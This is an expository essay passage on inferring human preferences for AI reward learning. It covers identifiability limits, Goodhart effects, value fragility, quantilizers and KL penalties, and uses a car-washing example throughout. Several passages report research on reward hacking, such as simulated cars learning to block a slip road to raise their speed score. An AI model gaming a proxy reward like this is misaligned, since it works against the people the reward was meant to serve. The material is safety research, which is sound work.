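So a person who wants U and plans well washes the car in the same way as a person who wants −U and plans as badly as possible. The second person would like a filthy, scratched car with nothing left in it, but always picks the action that is worst for getting one. A competent machine that inferred −U from this behaviour would maximise −U. Given a choice between the rinse, the hand wash, the solvent and throwing away the car's contents, it would throw away the contents, which is the option the owner values least.

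That explanation seems absurd, but we can't reject it in the usual way, by preferring a simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs, so the two explanations have almost the same complexity.

Some useless explanations are close to the shortest possible. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to compute the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Given the policy, it takes very little extra code to describe a person who wants nothing and simply acts this way, or one who gets a reward of 1 for each thing she does and always takes the largest immediate reward. On the second account, the owner skipped the wheel arches because she wanted to skip them.

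These results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct explanation was a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is longer than the useless ones. They argue that it would have to specify how strong each bias is, and explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and one person's judgements of her own values can change with the order of the questions. The account must therefore include choices that her behaviour doesn't settle. They add that people have looked for a simple method for thousands of years without finding one, though they admit this isn't proof. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

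### Six explanations for one set of bids

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, makes the argument more simply. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour, so recovering them requires information from another source.

His example is a man bidding for chocolate in an auction where it pays to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. Before each bid, the announcer mentions the number 60 or the number 0, then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". The man bids as follows:

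| Chocolate | After hearing 60 | After hearing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk ("sweet") | €50 | €30 |
| Dark ("sour") | €40 | €20 |

He might value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and have an anchoring bias, so that the announced number moves his bid up or down by €10. Or he might have no bias and enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. He might even prefer dark chocolate but have a "connotation bias", which adds €10 to his bid when he hears "sweet" and takes €10 off when he hears "sour". Armstrong lists six combinations that produce these bids:

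| What he wants | His biases |
|---|---|
| Milk chocolate, and prices near the announced number | None |
| Milk chocolate | Anchoring |
| Dark chocolate, and prices near the announced number | Connotation |
| Dark chocolate | Anchoring and connotation |
| Dark chocolate, pleasant descriptions, and prices near the announced number | None |
| Dark chocolate and pleasant descriptions | Anchoring |

Choosing one of the six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain. The choice would matter to anyone buying him a present, because he should get milk chocolate in the first two cases, dark in the next two, and dark with a nicer word on the label in the last two.

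Letting the man choose the announced number himself might not settle the question. Someone who enjoys naming prices close to that number would choose 0, so that he could enjoy naming a low price. Someone with an anchoring bias would choose his own valuation to cancel the effect, or a random number if he didn't know about the bias. But if the man chooses his own valuation, a learner can still explain this by supposing that he has no bias and also enjoys naming his own valuation when asked. Armstrong agrees that this sounds contrived, but argues that it does so only because we already assume that people want money, pursue it fairly efficiently and either notice the anchoring or think the number irrelevant. Those assumptions are true of people, but we don't get them from the bids.

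The wheel arches raise the same problem. Suppose the engineer asks the owner to begin with them, and she cleans them thoroughly. She seems to have skipped them before because she was tired. But a rational person who wants clean wheel arches only if she can do them in the first half hour would behave the same way. In Amin and Singh's experiments, a new environment could rule out a reward function because the agent was known to plan perfectly. Without information about how the person plans, a learner can keep the wrong reward function and change its model of her planning instead.

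### People read each other's wishes every day

Anyone who saw the owner look at the wheel arches, sigh and sit down on the step would guess that she was tired, and she would probably agree if asked. People make such judgements all the time and often get them right, which seems to conflict with a theorem that behaviour can't reveal preferences.

Mindermann and Armstrong reply that the theorem applies to people too. If people can infer one another's preferences from behaviour, and largely agree when they do, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. *Three anchorings* gives the example of anchoring, which almost everyone considers a bias. Nobody claims that people really value pricing things close to numbers they have recently heard. One plausible reason for this agreement is that people have similar minds, so each can use their own as a rough model of someone else's.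 The objection is then compatible with the theorem, because people can infer a lot from behaviour if they start with the right assumptions, but could infer nothing without any.

Despite the theorem, a rough assumption about people, such as that they usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, is enough to rule out the reversed owner who wants −U. Computer users similarly manage with a rough idea of what a file is, although the circuits alone don't determine what counts as one. But the assumption about people doesn't explain the wheel arches, because people who do well on the whole still make mistakes.

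In practice, a machine needs some way to get the assumptions that people take for granted. An engineer who judges that an inferred reward function seems right is already supplying some of them. This probably works well for ordinary owners and ordinary cars. It is less reliable for people unlike the engineer, and Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It is also less reliable for cases like the sculptor's wreck, where people have little shared experience to draw on.

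### Learning the mistakes from data

Modelling a person's bias incorrectly can be worse than ignoring it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that assumes she gives too much weight to immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again. Shah's team tried to learn the planner from data along with the reward.

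The theorem shows that how a person plans and what they want cannot both be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Two methods add such assumptions, and both assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also assumes that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The learner uses those tasks to train a planner, a model of how the person plans, and then uses the planner to infer the reward in the other tasks. The second method instead assumes that the person plans nearly optimally. The learner starts with a planner trained to imitate optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit what the person does.

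They tested both on simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, which makes people give too much weight to what is close. Someone with this bias may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when day 30 comes. A "naive" hyperbolic discounter doesn't foresee such changes of mind and may stop at a small reward on the way to a large one. Each type also had a noisy version, for 12 in all. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the reward it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

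| Method | Average over all 12 | Optimal | Optimal, noisy | Naive discounter, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 52.8% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn both | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
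| Learn both with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Use an exact planner instead of a neural network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 47.7% |

The method without the extra assumptions earned almost no reward, as the theorem would suggest. It still predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best when the researchers moved the walls, with 72.4% correct against 63.6% for the method that started from an optimal planner. Choosing the method by its predictions would therefore have selected the worst reward function, a case of low error with high regret.

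Learning the planner did better on average than assuming an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person. But all of these methods planned with a neural network, which is imprecise. Shah and colleagues conclude that this imprecision reduces performance much more than learning the biases improves it. The results for the optimal demonstrator support this, since the exact planner earned 98.1% there. The exact planner also did best on all six demonstrators without noise. However, it did very badly on some of the noisy ones, and its average over all 12 was lower than that of either successful learning method. So the paper's conclusion is too strong for its results as a whole. None of the demonstrators was a real person, and real people's biases may differ from one kind of task to another.

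In a 2020 conversation with Filan on AXRP, Shah himself said he wasn't at all convinced that the work would matter for aligning very capable AI. He expected a helpful system to read relevant books, survey the people affected and check its plans with the user, and to get well under a fifth of what it needed from watching people do the task.

### Which assumptions would be enough

A *normative assumption* is an assumption about how behaviour relates to preference that behaviour itself can't confirm. The most common is that people are rational, either exactly or on average. Rawat and Rust report that dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning both rely on it. Economists accept it because it lets them predict the effects of untried policies and judge whether those policies would make people better off. If people are rational, a learner that knows the environments and observes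 people in enough different ones can identify a reward function up to harmless changes, except for preferences about things such as the weather.

Shah thinks the noisy version, Boltzmann rationality, is a reasonable default because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. It handles occasional slips well, but when a mistake is habitual, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose that, under this model, an owner who wants clean wheel arches skips them 30% of the time, and one who doesn't care skips them half the time. One wash that leaves the arches dirty favours indifference by only 1.7 to 1, but 40 in a row favour it by more than 700 million to one, even if she wanted them clean and was simply tired every time.

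A learner that assumes people are perfectly rational can also infer preferences they don't have to make their behaviour fit that assumption. Shah's example is someone who wears a seat belt and eats a lot of cake. The learner may infer that this person wants to avoid violent accidents but doesn't mind dying from illnesses caused by eating cake. Filan's defence of eating the cake is reasonable, since people can value both a long life and dessert.

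Even the same choice probabilities can be explained in two ways. Rawat and Rust show that both fields arrive at similar formulas for these probabilities, in which better actions are more likely. Economists usually explain the apparent randomness by saying that the person sees something the observer doesn't. If the washer skips the roof one time in ten, perhaps it was already clean on those days, and a machine should respect her choice. Under the noisy-rationality reading, she skipped it by mistake, and a machine should wash it.

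Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan nearly optimally, which is weaker than assuming they are rational. This rules out the person who wants −U, and in their simulations it was enough to recover most of the reward. It doesn't settle whether the owner cares about clean wheel arches, because an owner who wants them clean but sometimes lapses and an owner who doesn't care are both nearly optimal.

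Knowing what the person wants in some tasks helps more, because it reveals her mistakes directly. If the engineer knew that she wanted every part of her own car clean and saw her skip more parts as the afternoon went on, the learner could allow for her tiredness when she cleaned other cars. But someone has to know her preferences in those first tasks. Filan suggested borrowing a method from economics and paying people in lottery tickets. The method assumes that people want to win and follow expected utility theory when they value the tickets. They would then value two tickets exactly twice as much as one, so the experimenter would know the reward.

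*Anchoring vs Taste* proposes distinguishing preferences from biases by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose she names a price of £1 for a bar of chocolate after watching a film in which chocolate sells for a penny, and £3 after one in which it sells for £100. She also names £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for one with them. The post divides the mind into a part that models the question and a part that assesses the price. If the first part passes the nuts on to the second as relevant, the taste for nuts is a preference. If the film affects the second part without the first passing it on, its influence is a bias. The post then describes a being that behaves identically but whose first part passes on the film and not the nuts. For this being, the film's influence would be a preference and the taste for nuts a bias.

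This assumption matches what most people would say about both cases, but a learner can apply it only if it knows something about what the person was thinking. It might learn this by asking her, or rely on a model trained on what people have written about themselves. For the wheel arches, it would need to know whether she decided they could stay dirty or was too tired to think about them at all, and a video of her putting the hose away would look the same either way.

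## How far good and bad solutions lie from the training data

The recordings do show the dirty wheel arches, even if nobody can tell from them what the owner wanted. But with a new kind of car or a new tool, the machine has to choose among methods that the washers never used, or never used in those circumstances. Some of these methods resemble what the washers did and others don't, and either kind can be good or bad. A machine that stays close to the data does well only if a good method is nearby, while one that searches more widely also has to recognise the bad methods further away.

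### Four jobs

One machine is an imitator trained on the thousand careful washes. Another is a maximiser, which has inferred a reward function from the same recordings and looks for the method that scores highest. As before, the recordings fit the reward 10c as well as they fit the owner's U = 10c − 20d − 15b. In this example, the maximiser has settled on 10c and predicts the result of every method correctly.

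On the first job, the machines are given a new saloon car and the usual tools. Washing it with a sponge is a good solution that lies close to the training data, and both machines choose it.

The next car is a convertible with its roof down. The washers hosed every car, so a hose wash is near the data, but here it soaks the seats and the electronics under them (d = 0.5). It also rinses the crumbs out of the interior, which brings c to 0.95. The imitator probably uses the hose, because no recording shows a washer avoiding it when the roof is open. The maximiser uses it because rinsing out the crumbs raises c. A sponge and bucket would have given the owner 9 instead of −0.5.

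In the third job, a hosepipe ban leaves the machines without water. The maximiser picks a waterless spray, wiped off with a soft cloth, which reaches c = 0.85 and does no damage. This solution is far from the data, since every recorded wash was wet. The imitator has nothing suitable to copy and might rub the car with a dry sponge, which removes half the dirt and scratches the paint (c = 0.5, d = 0.2).

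The last job is another saloon, with a tin of solvent on the shelf. Using solvent is also far from the training data, and it strips the paint. The imitator almost certainly leaves the solvent alone, while the maximiser uses it.

| Job | Solution in question | Distance | Owner's U | U with the imitator | U with the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New saloon | Sponge wash | near | 9 | 9 | 9 |
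| Convertible, roof down | Hose wash | near | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hosepipe ban | Waterless spray | far | 8.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Saloon, solvent on the shelf | Solvent | far | −2 | 9 | −2 |

The maximiser scores 7.5 points more than the imitator in the drought and 11 points fewer when solvent is present. With these invented numbers, it does better overall only if droughts are at least one and a half times as common as tins of solvent. A maximiser with the true U would have done well on all four jobs, so distance from the training data does no harm when the reward function is right.

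The comparison can be exact. Let D(x) be the distance of method x from the data, and let k be the furthest distance that a machine will search. Then

best(k) = the highest U(x) among methods with D(x) ≤ k

got(k) = U(x̂), where x̂ is the method with the highest learned reward among those with D(x) ≤ k

The regret of a search of width k is the difference between best(k) and got(k). In the drought, widening the search raises both from 1 to 8.5. With solvent on the shelf, widening the search leaves best(k) at 9 but lowers got(k) to −2.

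### What counts as far

All this assumes a way to measure D. One common choice is the density ratio, which compares how often a policy does something with how often it happens in the data:

w(s, a) = μ_policy(s, a) / μ_data(s, a)

Here μ is the share of time spent in situation s taking action a, often with less weight on later steps. A ratio of 50 means that the policy takes action a in situation s fifty times as often as the demonstrators do.

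Describing a whole policy with one number requires averaging the ratios. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log w over everything the policy does, and the chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of w − 1. The two can rank policies differently. For example, in a larger set of recordings, half the washers might start with the roof and half with the doors, and one job in a thousand might involve solvent. One new policy always starts with the roof and otherwise behaves like the washers. Another starts with the roof half the time, as the washers do, but uses solvent in one job out of twenty.

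| Policy | Highest density ratio | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always starts with the roof | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Uses solvent in 5% of jobs | 50 | 0.15 | 2.4 |

The harmless habit is further from the data than the solvent by KL divergence, but closer by χ². The logarithm in the KL divergence shrinks large ratios, so doing a very rare thing fifty times too often adds little to the total. Both measures become infinite as soon as a policy uses a method that never occurs in the data, so they can't be used to distinguish the spray from the solvent.

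It also matters whether the measure compares actions or the states they lead to. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy optimized to save money tends to give slightly less insulin at each step than the original policy would. Its actions are much like the original policy's, but the small differences add up, and the patients' blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range, which seldom happened under the original policy.

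The convertible and the drought show a complete reversal of this kind. The hose wash is nearer to the data by method, because the spray and its cloth are both absent from the data, but the spray is nearer by outcome. A recorded hand wash ends at about c = 0.9, d = 0 and b = 0. The spray ends at a straight-line distance of 0.05 from that point, and the hose wash on the convertible ends 0.5 away.

Measuring by outcome looks better here only because c, d and b were chosen to be what the owner cares about. An engineer who could measure distance in terms of damage and lost belongings would already have most of the information the recordings were meant to supply.

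The engineer could instead let a network learn the measure. A trained network turns an input, such as a video of a job, into a list of numbers φ(x), and the distance between two jobs is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖. This distance is finite even for a method that nobody has recorded, but its usefulness depends on which differences the network has learned to detect. On video, waterless cleaning and cleaning with solvent look nearly the same, because both show a person wiping a door with a damp cloth. A network that was also given the text on the bottle labels might place them far apart.

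### Is value fragile?

How distance is measured is central to the debate over whether human values are "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it had reliably inherited the details of human morality. The AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that any small distance between a description of what is good and what is actually good would mean losing everything.

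John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that "distance" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. Outcomes that seem similar to people may be far apart in a network's representation of the world, and vice versa. Value could therefore be robust under a human measure of similarity but fragile under one based on the network's representation. He thought it was certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

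One simple measure of distance compares photographs pixel by pixel. Moving the car a foot to the left changes a large share of the pixels, but the owner doesn't care. She cares a lot about a long scratch, which changes very few pixels, so a tiny change under this measure can ruin the outcome. The same preferences are robust when measured by c, d and b, because a change of 0.01 in any one of the three alters U by at most 0.2.

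One reply is that machine learning is good at finding better measures of similarity. No simple rule about pixels will recognise a tree, yet networks recognise trees. Wentworth answered that a network can predict images very well without grouping things the way people do, and that nobody knows how to check whether it does. His critics were predicting what would probably happen, while he wanted something closer to the assurance an engineer needs before building the world's largest bridge, when it isn't enough that earlier bridges stayed up. Which standard is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a car wash, a good prediction is probably enough, since a mistake would ruin only one car.

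Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the argument ignored what a system does with its goals. In his view, fragility describes how sensitive the final outcome is to an error in those goals, so it depends on the system as well as the error. The score 10c is equally wrong in every machine, but the outcomes can differ. A machine that searches for the maximum uses the solvent, for a U of −2, while one that stops at the first method to score 8 or more might use the quick rinse, for a U of 8. Two people could therefore agree on the measure of distance but disagree about fragility, because one expects powerful maximisers and the other expects systems that people keep correcting.

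Wentworth defended leaving the machine out, arguing that if researchers can work out separately which errors in a goal are harmful, they can apply the answer to many scenarios. The two of them came close to agreeing on a formulation that keeps both parts. The question is whether, among the outcomes *the machine can reach*, the one that maximises a slightly wrong utility u′ is also nearly the best under the true utility u. A machine that can affect only the shine of the dashboard may do little harm even with a badly wrong reward. Near the best outcome, the harm depends on whether the machine can move in a direction that the owner cares about.

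### Why a search finds distant errors

Training corrects a learned reward function's errors where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, the function can score a method too high or too low, and a maximiser ends up choosing methods that are scored too high.

Suppose the learned reward correctly scores the hand wash at 9. Some unrecorded methods are worth 0 to the owner, but the learned reward gives each of them a random score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Among ten such methods, the highest score will average about 4.6, so the hand wash will usually win. Among a thousand, it will average about 9.7, so a worthless method will usually win. The learned reward is no worse in the second case, but the machine has looked at more options.

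More search also tends to mean more distance. A simple way to optimise a language model is to draw n answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a standard formula for how far this moves the output from the original model:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 10 answers gives 1.4, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

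Laidlaw and colleagues describe an example of this in a traffic simulator, where a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, but the cars' reward is average speed. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers. When trained to maximise the reward, the automated cars learn to block the slip road, so that traffic already on the motorway moves freely while everyone trying to join it waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a slip road, so ordinary driving would not have exposed the flaw in the reward.

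The researchers found the same pattern in all five environments. They started from a sensible base policy and checked that the proxy reward was correlated with the true reward over that policy's behaviour. They then trained a policy on the proxy without constraining it to stay near the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

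| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | After optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | rewards average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | ignores their political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin (thousands) | puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | pays for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

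The table shows that a proxy can be reasonable for everything in the data and still make things much worse. Laidlaw and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which they define as a fall in true reward below the base policy's level, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition. The table doesn't show how common the problem is, because all of its examples are simulations that the researchers picked as likely to have it.

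### Two Goodhart effects

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind this, and two of them explain most failures of learned rewards.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggests. Wen and colleagues write the learned reward as r = r* + z, where r* is the true reward and z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, the best estimate of the true reward is

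expected r* = r · σ*² / (σ*² + σ_z²)

where σ* and σ_z are the standard deviations of the true reward and the noise. When the two are equal, the machine should expect half of what the learned reward promises. Such a reward function would rank 75% of random pairs correctly.

In this model, the method with the highest score is still the best choice in expectation, even though it should deliver only half the improvement its score predicts. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because a machine with information about how noisy its scores are can discount them. For example, if it had been told that the scores of the thousand worthless methods were pure noise, it would ignore them and wash the car by hand.

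In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the machine outside the range where the correlation exists. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour can be sharp. The solvent is an example of the extremal form. In the thousand recorded washes, d and b are always 0, so U equals 10c and the correlation is perfect, with no noise to discount. Nothing in the recordings suggests that the relationship will fail.

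The two are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple sum of a goal and an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that, among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

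Wen's team saw signs of both effects in language models. They treated one reward model as the true reward and optimised answers against others. With one choice of true reward, the true score hardly fell as optimisation went on. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned rewards, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Regressional error alone would not predict this difference.

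### Low average error, high regret

Engineers usually judge a learned reward by its average error on data like the training data. "Low training error does not guarantee low regret" is the subtitle of a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues, and the car gives a simple example. If one recorded job in 10,000 involves solvent, and the learned reward is exactly right for every other job but gives solvent 10 instead of −2, the average error is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. A maximiser that can get solvent will use it on every car, and its regret each time is 9 − (−2) = 11. If solvent appears in only one job in a million, the average error falls to 0.000012, but the regret is still 11.

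The mismatch can occur only if the overrated method is so rare in the data that its error barely affects the average, and the machine is free to use that method often. If the error were at most ε for *every* available method, regret could not exceed 2ε, because the learned reward could overrate the chosen method and underrate the best one by at most ε each. A reward that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore fairly safe, but one that is very accurate on the data can be dangerous if it is badly wrong elsewhere.

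*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that more data of the same kind may not help when rewards are learned from comparisons. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people are more likely to choose the better of two options when its advantage is larger. The standard method finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, when weighted by how well the data cover each direction in feature space. Yet for any n above 1, there are cases where a policy that picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average. A more pessimistic estimate, which marks down poorly covered options, avoids this under the same assumption about coverage.

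Suppose an engineer training a car-wash machine has a million comparisons between sponge washes, and one between a sponge wash and a new polish that is worse by 1 point. In the choice model that Zhu and colleagues use, the worse option wins a single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. If the polish wins, the standard method rates it above the sponge wash, and the machine polishes every car. The expected loss is about 0.27 points per car, and another million comparisons between sponge washes would not change it.

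Laidlaw and colleagues show how distance enters the sum. Let r now stand for the correlation between the learned and the true reward over the data, and measure both rewards in units of their standard deviation there. Then for any new policy

true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

where χ² is the divergence between what the policy does and what is in the data. The reasoning takes two steps. The part of the learned reward that the true one doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − r² in the data. A policy at divergence χ² can raise the average of that part by no more than the square root in the formula, so any learned gain beyond that amount must be real.

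If r = 0.8 and the learned gain is 2, the true gain is at least 0.25 at χ² = 9. At χ² = 100, the result guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 5. The result requires r to be positive and applies only to policies that never do anything absent from the data. It therefore gives no protection against a policy that uses solvent, which none of the washers used, even though the correlation in the recordings is perfect.

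Wen and colleagues tested how much the mismatch matters in practice. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, treated each in turn as the truth, and optimised a language model against the others. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the result, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the language model kept the best of n answers and 0.61 when it trained by reinforcement learning, which optimises more aggressively. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. The experiment used a reward model as the truth in place of a person, so it measures how errors spread from one network to another.

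*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the answers in the benchmark differ from those the model in training produces. When Wen's team built test sets from the trained model's own answers, prediction got slightly better for reinforcement learning but worse for best-of-n. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model had written them. For reinforcement learning, the most informative comparisons were between very good answers and middling ones, presumably because its stronger optimisation produces answers in that range.

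### The most face-like face

Grace pointed to image generators as more hopeful evidence. They learn from examples to produce realistic human faces, even though nobody could write down everything that makes a face convincing. Someone might have expected them to leave out something vital, like the nose. Perhaps networks can learn human values equally well.

Critics replied that the right test is the image that a face detector scores highest, not an ordinary generated face, because a machine that acts on a learned idea of value looks for the outcome that scores highest. Simple methods that optimise an image directly for a high score from a network tend to produce noise and nonsensical patterns.

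Defenders of the analogy pointed out that generators work differently. StyleGAN2, one of the generators in question, turns random numbers into a face, and setting all of these numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal one. A planning system could similarly sample from plausible futures, using a learned measure of value only to steer the sampling.

The critics accepted that this kind of steering can work, but thought it worked because the pictures stay typical of the training data. One of them predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces could hardly be steered into producing a good face. He thought the best plans might be just as unlike anything people have done before. His opponent replied that a planner could keep learning from its own results, as people do when they plan for strange futures.

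Each side's test is right for a different machine. Typical faces are decent evidence about an imitator, because it samples. They suggest that a network can learn a complicated concept from familiar examples without dropping an essential part, which is more than many people expected. But they are little evidence that a maximiser's score will remain reliable when the maximiser searches for high-scoring outputs. A generator that has never seen a face is like the imitator during the hosepipe ban, when everything typical involves water.

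### Where there may be no preference to find

The four jobs all have a true U, and so a right answer, whether or not the machine knows it. But Armstrong argues that a person's preferences may be undefined in very distant situations. His example is a rich man who is asked what he would want if he were poor. The man says he would put saving before spending and ask his personal accountant for advice, but if he actually became poor, he would put spending first.

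The accountant is easy to dismiss, because a poor man wouldn't have one. Choosing between the other two is harder. The wish to save is the man's current view, but he would abandon it if he became poor, and might resent a machine that held him to it. He doesn't have the wish to spend now and may never have it. That wish could also depend on whether he lost his money through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. If the machine can influence how he loses his money, it can influence the preference it is supposed to serve.

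Armstrong doesn't think that distance alone makes a world ambiguous. A world with spaceships and today's morality is distant but not ambiguous, and neither is waterless cleaning, which the owner could judge as soon as someone explained it. His harder case is a world of people copied imperfectly into computers. He suggests that a machine might do best to avoid such a world instead of trying to work out how human preferences apply to it. Regret would be undefined there, because it is measured from the best available outcome, and nobody's preferences yet determine which outcome that is.

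## Staying near the data and asking when unsure

A machine that has only the recordings can't easily judge a method that nobody has demonstrated, such as waterless cleaning, but the owner can. The machine can stay close to what the washers did, avoid anything whose value is in doubt, or ask her. Even when these precautions work, the machine passes up good methods or takes up the owner's time.

### Choosing from the best tenth

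Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating and maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her algorithm, the *quantilizer*, which works as follows:

1. Take the methods a demonstrator might use, with the probability of each.
2. Rank them by the learned reward.
3. Keep the highest-ranked methods that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
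4. Pick one of these at random, in the proportions in which the demonstrator would use them.

With q = 1 this is imitation. As q approaches 0, it becomes maximisation among the methods that the demonstrator might use.

A quantilizer that keeps only a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining method at most 1/q times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, even if nobody has listed the possible harms. If careful washers ruin 0.1% of cars, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ruins at most 0.1% / 0.1 = 1%.

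Suppose the harm comes from solvent, which the washers use in one job in a thousand, and the learned reward is again 10c. Solvent then ranks first, so the cutoff never removes it. The cleanliness figures below are invented.

| q | Average c of the hand washes kept | Jobs with solvent | Owner's average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 8.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1% | 9.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 10% | 8.62 |
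| 0.001 | none kept | 100% | −2 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1, but to work that out, the engineer would need to know how often the washers do harm and how severe that harm is. A garage that stripped one car in a hundred would also soon go out of business, regardless of its average.

No other strategy with the same guarantee earns a higher learned reward. A strategy that used some method more than 1/q times as often as the washers do would break the guarantee if that method were the only harmful one. A strategy that keeps the guarantee therefore earns the most by using the top-ranked methods up to that limit.

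The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes many separate choices. Two cleaning products might be harmless alone but give off a poisonous gas together. If a washer independently picks each product in one job in 100, she combines them in one job in 10,000. Quantilizing each choice with q = 0.1 could raise both probabilities to one in ten, and the combination to one job in 100. Quantilizing whole jobs would limit the combination to one job in 1,000, but then the machine has to rank complete jobs in advance.

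During the hosepipe ban, a quantilizer will never choose the waterless spray, because no washer used it. With the convertible, it is no safer than the imitator. If its model predicts that the washers would nearly always use the hose, capping its harm rate at ten times theirs has no effect.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the part of the true reward that the learned reward leaves out. For this owner, the omitted part is −20d − 15b, which is never above zero, so the condition holds. But suppose she has lost a pair of earrings worth 100 points to her, and one washer in twenty looks under the seats, which leaves less time for the bodywork. An imitator would sometimes find the earrings, but a quantilizer that ranks jobs by cleanliness would discard the jobs that include that search.

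Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people and a deliberately flawed reward. A one-legged hopping robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, although the true aim was to travel far without falling. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also did much better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason they did worse, since the best hundredth of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

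### A penalty for leaving the imitator

Developers of language models commonly use a softer restraint. They start from a base policy, usually a model trained to predict human text, and choose the policy that maximises

expected learned reward − β · KL(policy ‖ base policy)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base. The best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If solvent has a base probability of 0.001 and scores 10, and every other job is a hand wash that scores 9, then β = 1 raises the use of solvent to about 0.27% of jobs. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96%.

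A limit on KL divergence is much looser than a quantilizer's limit on how often it can use each method. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the washers and uses solvent in at most 1% of jobs. Another policy with the same divergence could use solvent in about 43% of jobs, and a policy with a divergence of 6.9 could use it in every job.

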